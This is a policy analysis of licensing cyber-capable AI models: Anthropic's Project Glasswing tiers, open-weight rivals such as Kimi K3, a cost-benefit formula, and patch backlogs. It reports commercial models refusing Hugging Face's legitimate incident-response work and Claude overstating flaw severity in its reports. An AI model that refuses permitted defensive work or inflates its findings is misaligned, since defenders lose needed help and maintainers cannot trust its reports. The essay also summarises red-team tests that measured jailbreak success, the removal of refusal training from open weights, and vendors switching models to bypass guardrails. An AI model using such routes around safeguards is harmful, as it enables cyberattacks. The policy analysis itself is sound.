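It ranked defenders by how much other people's security depends on them and how capable they are of using the model safely. A company that makes a widely used operating system scores high on both. A rural hospital matters a great deal to its patients but may have nobody who can run the model or guard the account. An independent researcher may be less critical but can use the model to find flaws in software that thousands of companies use.

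Ranking defenders only by skill would leave out hospitals, which may need help most. The Institute proposed that someone else run the model for such defenders. In one of its schemes, a government or other operator keeps sole access to a very powerful system and uses it to test other organizations' defenses.

The categories also go out of date quickly. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to about 50 organizations. By October a vetted individual could apply to use Mythos 5.1 for defensive work. A lab should therefore review its tiers each time a stronger model appears.

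### From 50 organizations to open applications

The first Glasswing members included Microsoft, Nvidia and Google. In June Anthropic added about 150 organizations in more than 15 countries. Some were in the power, water, healthcare and communications sectors, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

The first 200 members were still a tiny share of the world's defenders. SecurityBrief US reports Anthropic's estimate that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers may eventually need advanced cyber tools. Even if the number is only 200,000, those members made up 0.1% of it. In October, Anthropic opened all three tiers to applications.

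More access doesn't automatically make software safer, because a flaw that someone has found is still dangerous until someone else fixes it. By June the first 50 or so members had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, Anthropic reported. Four months later, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the program hadn't reduced cyber risk enough.

### Foreign agencies

ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and NATO were among the June additions, according to a Financial Times report cited by SiliconANGLE. Techzine says only that ENISA was invited. Any access the EU got lasted only days before the US export order ended it. Some Glasswing members kept the older Mythos Preview through the shutdown, but Techzine reports that ENISA wasn't one of them.

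Its position under the newer framework isn't much clearer. Only participating companies can see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and in August it was uncertain whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner. Chatham House argues that excluding allies and foreign AI safety institutes weakens the cooperation everybody would need in a shared crisis, such as a global financial crash.

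American officials also have reason to worry that each foreign partner is one more place from which a model's output could leak, and that US investigators can't easily search an office abroad. But the risk varies a lot between countries. A lab should judge a foreign agency by the same criteria as any other applicant, including its legal duties to report flaws and the security of its accounts. A German incident-response team that did well on both would be a safer licensee than a careless one in Texas.

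### Small utilities and hospitals

The June 2 order told CISA, the US agency for civilian cybersecurity, to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models "where appropriate". The government was still working out its own access. Eight days later, *Lack of White House guidance has complicated agency Mythos adoption* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that technology leaders at federal agencies lacked clear directions for getting Anthropic's Mythos model. By July, CISA was reportedly using Mythos to look for bugs in government code (Stanciuc, 2026, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic’s Mythos to audit government code*).

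For a small water company, a lack of staff time is a bigger obstacle than the application. The company may have only one IT person, whose other duties leave no time to check a list of 300 possible flaws.

Anthropic's Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which started in October, sends engineers to work on site with the people who protect power, water and transport systems. This help is valuable but hard to expand. If each visit took one engineer two weeks, 100 engineers could reach about 2,500 organizations a year, a small fraction of the hundreds of thousands in Anthropic's estimate.

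Security vendors can reach far more utilities, because a vendor with its own license could check a pump controller once and send the results to every utility that uses it. The utility wouldn't need a license, but it would still need somebody to install the fix, possibly on equipment that can't be switched off for long. Public money might do more good paying for that work than for direct access to a model.

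### Open-source maintainers

Many companies depend on software that volunteers maintain. Since October, Anthropic has offered these volunteers free regular scans of their projects through a service called OSS Scanner. Anthropic also created a $35 million fund in August, after donating $4 million directly to open-source security organizations through Glasswing.

The $35 million is in credits for using Claude. Credits can pay for finding flaws and drafting patches, but a volunteer still has to read each patch and check that it doesn't break anything. The fund also began with a few large pilot grants, so most projects had to wait. A lab that scans a project should offer to pay a maintainer to review the results, and should limit how many reports it sends at once.

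A lone maintainer who wants to use a relaxed model directly can get only Defense Access from Anthropic, but that should be enough for most repairs.

### Military and police suppliers

The June 5 memorandum is meant to get the best models to national security staff quickly, but Anthropic's first October rules included a warning about firms that mainly serve national security customers or the police. The current rules omit that warning, so these firms don't know whether they are eligible.

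A government red team can apply for Red Team Access directly, so the lab knows who will use the model. A contractor is a harder case because it may find a flaw while testing a base's network and then sell the exploit to another customer that wants to use it in an attack. But refusing every such contractor would weaken the protection of military networks, which are among those foreign spies most want to enter.

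A lab could license a contractor's defensive work and exclude the rest. For example, a company that sells phone-hacking tools to the police could get Defense Access to protect its own network, but not Red Team Access to build more tools. An auditor would have to check that the team protecting the network was separate from the team building the tools.

### How widely should labs grant access?

Hugging Face's response to its July break-in is a good argument for wider access. Its security team tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safeguards blocked the work, according to *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (Ondrejka, 2026). The team switched to a Chinese open-weight model on its own machines and got through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Ondrejka, a technology executive at a company that sells planning software to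 the military, acknowledges a commercial interest in looser rules. The example is still persuasive because the team's work was urgent and legitimate.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that customers were also frustrated when Anthropic shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. A defender who depends on a company or government for access can lose it through no fault of their own.

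People who fear wide access also have a strong case. Ondrejka accepts that verified access doesn't remove the danger, since an intruder can steal credentials. The number of potential bad insiders also grows with the number of users. If each organization has five users and 1 user in 1,000 is willing to misuse the model, 200 organizations will have about one such user in total, and 200,000 organizations will have about 1,000.

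The benefits probably don't grow as fast. The first members included companies whose software runs on a large share of the world's computers, so one repair there protects many people. The 200,000th licensee may protect only itself. But that licensee may also have the weakest defenses, and ransomware gangs attack small organizations too.

The two sides disagree more about direct control of the model than about defensive results. A lab can offer scans and patches widely at fairly low risk, and it can open Defense Access to anyone who passes the checks. It can then expand the exploit-building tiers only as fast as it can review their alerts. Red Team applications are already running late, so Anthropic should hire more reviewers before it admits more teams.

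## Does licensing help if similar capability is available elsewhere?

An attacker who can't get a license from OpenAI or Anthropic can download an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can copy and run. The developer can't monitor or withdraw the copies. Testers have also bypassed the safeguards on public closed models. Critics therefore argue that licensing burdens only honest people, because defenders fill in forms and put up with refusals while criminals use something else, just as a gang that loses Cobalt Strike can download a free attack tool.

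How much this matters depends on how good the alternatives are and on whether defenders can use them too.

### What open-weight models will answer

Scale AI, a company that tests models for AI developers, sent 1,849 prompts to six models in September 2026. The human-written prompts covered eight kinds of attack work and 20 tactics for getting a model to cooperate. An AI judge counted an answer as a violation if it was geared to attack and specific enough to act on. In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) reported in November that the leading open-weight model produced a violation on 44% of the prompts. The rate was under 16% for every closed frontier model, and the two lowest rates were under 1%.

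The open model produced about 810 violations, and each closed model produced fewer than 300. Each prompt was a single message, so the results don't show what a persistent attacker could get over a long conversation. The test also measured willingness more than skill, because an answer could count as a violation without containing a working exploit. Scale sells this kind of testing, which gives it a reason to publish striking numbers, but that incentive probably doesn't account for a gap this wide.

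Refusals are a weak barrier in an open model. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) points out that anyone who has the parameters can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse. Filters, monitoring and bans work only while the developer controls access, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*.

### Four to seven months behind

In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months on hacking tasks. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, it did about as well as a Claude model from November 2025.

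The gap was still wide for the hardest work. AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released that month, on 41 flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 never gained full control of the program, while the most capable models did so on an average of 20 flaws. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading US models.

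K3 completed the whole attack on a simulated network in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once someone gave it access. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

Moonshot closed much of this gap with its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it launched on October 23 and whose weights it published by November 4. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 to vetted defenders in June, so anybody could download a comparable model about five months later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger defenses than the earlier ones, though neither finished the hardest network.

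AISI says the gap between open and closed models has "broadly held" because the closed models have improved too. Mythos 5 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model. The tests also cover few networks, so models that did "about equally well" on them may differ on other kinds of attack.

### What Moonshot removed

Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that Moonshot removed cyberattack material from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse of the open release. Moonshot also trained a version that kept the material and compared the two on its own test of exploiting real software flaws.

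| Open-weight model | Tasks solved on Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts (not released) | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled K3.1 Pro's failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, and left it scoring below DeepSeek's model, which the full version would have beaten. *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026) quotes Moonshot's aim of not releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and the cuts fit that aim. But an attacker who wanted the more capable model could use DeepSeek's, so the cuts withheld little that attackers couldn't already get.

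Restrictions might achieve more if every developer of open models adopted them. In October the Chinese government proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding software flaws. The proposal was still open for comment, and it isn't clear whether it would cover a general-purpose model that is good at both. Even a strict rule couldn't remove copies people have already downloaded.

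Restrictions on closed models may also slow progress in open ones. US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi on the answers of Anthropic's models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could explain K3's poor exploit scores, since Anthropic's filters block advanced attack requests and the training data would have lacked answers to them. K3.1 Pro is evidence that any such protection is limited. Its score on Moonshot's test more than doubled even though Moonshot deliberately left out attack material. Moonshot kept the general coding skills, which probably carry over to writing exploits.

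### Why security vendors want open models

Defenders are switching to open-weight models too, as Hugging Face did after its July break-in. The company's engineers wrote that the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable "treated reverse-engineering an exploit the same as launching one", according to TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails* (2026). The study of student defenders found similar refusals in much older models.

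In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) calls the time defenders lose to such refusals a penalty that attackers don't face. Bianco, who works for Cisco's security research group, Talos, advises security teams to track how often their models refuse and to have a fallback ready. In July, 15 security vendors formed the Agentic SOC Alliance, which has proposed a design that lets security teams switch models when one refuses a task.

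Defenders might switch to a model on their own hardware for reasons other than refusals. It keeps clients' secrets in-house, no lab can withdraw it, and it may be cheaper. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, one long simulated attack would cost about $85 with either of two Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

All of these vendors have products to sell. A vendor that can switch suppliers can bargain for a lower price, and "our product won't refuse" is a good sales pitch. Cisco is also a member of Project Glasswing, so it already has access to restricted models that most of its customers can't use. The vendors' complaint can still be valid, since Hugging Face's problem was real, but they have little reason to publicize refusals that stopped criminals.

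Bianco also concedes that most organizations couldn't do what Hugging Face did. Hugging Face's business is hosting open models. Kimi K3 has nearly 3 trillion parameters, and a small hospital can't run a model that large on its own machines, so it would have to rely on a vendor.

For many of these teams, a license would solve the immediate problem. Anthropic's Defense Access and OpenAI's Daybreak Blue both cover malware analysis and incident response, the work that Claude refused to do for Hugging Face. The burden that critics describe comes mostly from the public model's safeguards. Licensing lifts those safeguards for some people, while the critics' alternative is to lift them for everyone.

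### The value of one approval

A simple formula helps to show when outside alternatives should change a lab's decision. The value of approving one applicant is

V = *pB*(1 − *d*) − (1 − *p*)*H*(1 − *s*)

Here *p* is the chance that the licensee is honest, *B* is the benefit an honest licensee produces with the model, and *H* is the harm a malicious one does with it. An honest licensee could produce a share *d* of the benefit without the license, and a malicious one could do a share *s* of the harm without it. Only the remaining benefit or harm is an effect of the license.

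Suppose *p* is 0.999, close to the result of the earlier vetting example, *B* is 1 and *H* is 2,000. These numbers are invented.

| What is available without the license | *d* | *s* | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | −1.0 |
| Most of the harm | 0 | 0.8 | +0.6 |
| Most of the benefit | 0.8 | 0 | −1.8 |
| Most of both | 0.8 | 0.8 | −0.2 |

In the first row, the lab should reject the applicant, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of so much harm outweighs the benefit. The second row shows the critics' case. If criminals can do most of the damage anyway, refusing honest firms prevents little harm, and approval becomes worthwhile.

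But defenders can also download any model that criminals can. In the last row, the license adds only a fifth of the benefit and a fifth of the harm. Approval is still a bad idea, though less is at stake. Whenever *d* and *s* are equal, outside alternatives bring V closer to zero but don't change its sign. The critics therefore need to show that attackers can replace the licensed model more easily than defenders can.

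They may be right about some work. A ransomware gang can pick weakly defended victims, and K3 could already attack those in July. The gang needs only one exploitable flaw, while a defender wants to find them all. Palo Alto Networks, another security vendor, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the flaws in its tests and that the major models' findings overlapped surprisingly little, TechTarget reports. A defender who loses access to one good model could therefore miss many flaws, even if another model scores about as well.

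For attacks on well-defended software, *s* was much lower last summer. K3 didn't take control of Chrome's engine in any of the 41 tests, which suggests that a criminal with a stolen license could have done things that weren't possible with open models. Both shares rise as open models improve, and fall again for each new closed model that is well ahead of them.

The formula also applies to dropping licenses altogether. Suppose a lab relaxed the model for everyone and 1 user in 100 was malicious. If defenders had no alternative (*d* = 0), this would be worthwhile only if attackers could already do more than about 95% of the harm without the model. With vetting, and *p* back at 0.999, the threshold is about 50%. Between those two figures, relaxed access is worthwhile only with vetting. The case for dropping vetting is strong only when the alternatives are nearly as good as the licensed model.

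This calculation leaves out the cost of vetting and the honest applicants that vetting wrongly rejects. It also adds up approvals one at a time, although a criminal may need only one.

### Did Project Glasswing's head start work?

If open models catch up in about five months, a license can't keep a capability away from attackers for long. It can still give defenders time to fix their software first, which was Anthropic's aim for Project Glasswing. That head start helps only if defenders can fix vulnerabilities as fast as they find them.

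Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, reports that most of the first partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws within a month. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier disputes that Mythos finds flaws better than other models and complains that Anthropic refuses to release details. Mozilla's result is some evidence against the first point, though its staff may also have searched harder the second time. The complaint is fair, since Anthropic's own update gave no total for how many of their roughly 10,000 serious flaws the partners had fixed.

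More is public about Anthropic's own scans of open-source software. By its own rating, the model had found 6,202 serious flaws in more than 1,000 projects by May. Reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and 1,094 (62.4%) were serious.

Patching was much slower. The May figures come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026). They include flaws of every severity.

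| Open-source flaws | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Known to be patched | 97 (6%) | 629 (12%) |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The backlog nearly tripled even though the share of reports patched doubled. Between the two dates, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic sent no more reports.

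The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic doesn't hear about every patch, and some of the reports were too recent for anyone to have acted on them. Others may not describe real flaws. By October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked to receive everything (Poireault, 2026, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*). Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, examined 34 of 45 reports and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities. Six were real but minor, and nine still needed an assessment.

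Stenberg's experience looks very different from the 94.2% accuracy that Anthropic now claims, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) indicates that this rate covers only findings that outside firms have reviewed. Curl is also a single, closely examined project and may not be typical. The evidence is stronger that Claude exaggerates severity. Garrity (2026) found in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that, among findings both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude called 91.5% serious and the maintainers 51.3%.

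In November, Garrity's employer VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, published a harsher verdict. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings, a rate of about 0.6%. That comparison is too harsh, because the findings include every possible flaw Claude flagged, before anyone checked it, while the fixes include only those in Anthropic's public ledger. The 12% in the table is a fairer measure, though still low.

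VulnCheck also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 cataloged flaws it could attribute to Anthropic, and takes this as a sign that the danger was overstated. The low count could equally mean that defenders used their head start to patch the flaws in time.

The duplicates are a bigger problem for the head-start argument, because if honest researchers can find the same flaws independently, attackers can too. Anthropic's ledger listed two findings as duplicates in September and 1,670 in November. Some may be flaws that Claude reported twice, but Garrity had warned that other people would find the same flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. In 18 earlier cases, somebody had patched the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

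The main shortage is of people to review and patch flaws. By October Anthropic had identified more than 29,000 possible flaws and had manually reviewed only about 6,000. Some maintainers had asked it months earlier to slow down because they needed time to write patches. Companies that repair their own code do much better, since they don't have to wait for a volunteer. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security patched more than 2,100 flaws using Claude Opus 4.7, which didn't require a license.

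Seven months passed between the launch of Glasswing and the release of K3.1 Pro's weights. This helped a company like Mozilla, which could fix a list of flaws in its browser within weeks. Open-source maintainers benefited much less, and more time alone wouldn't solve their problem, because new reports arrived more than six times as fast as patches.
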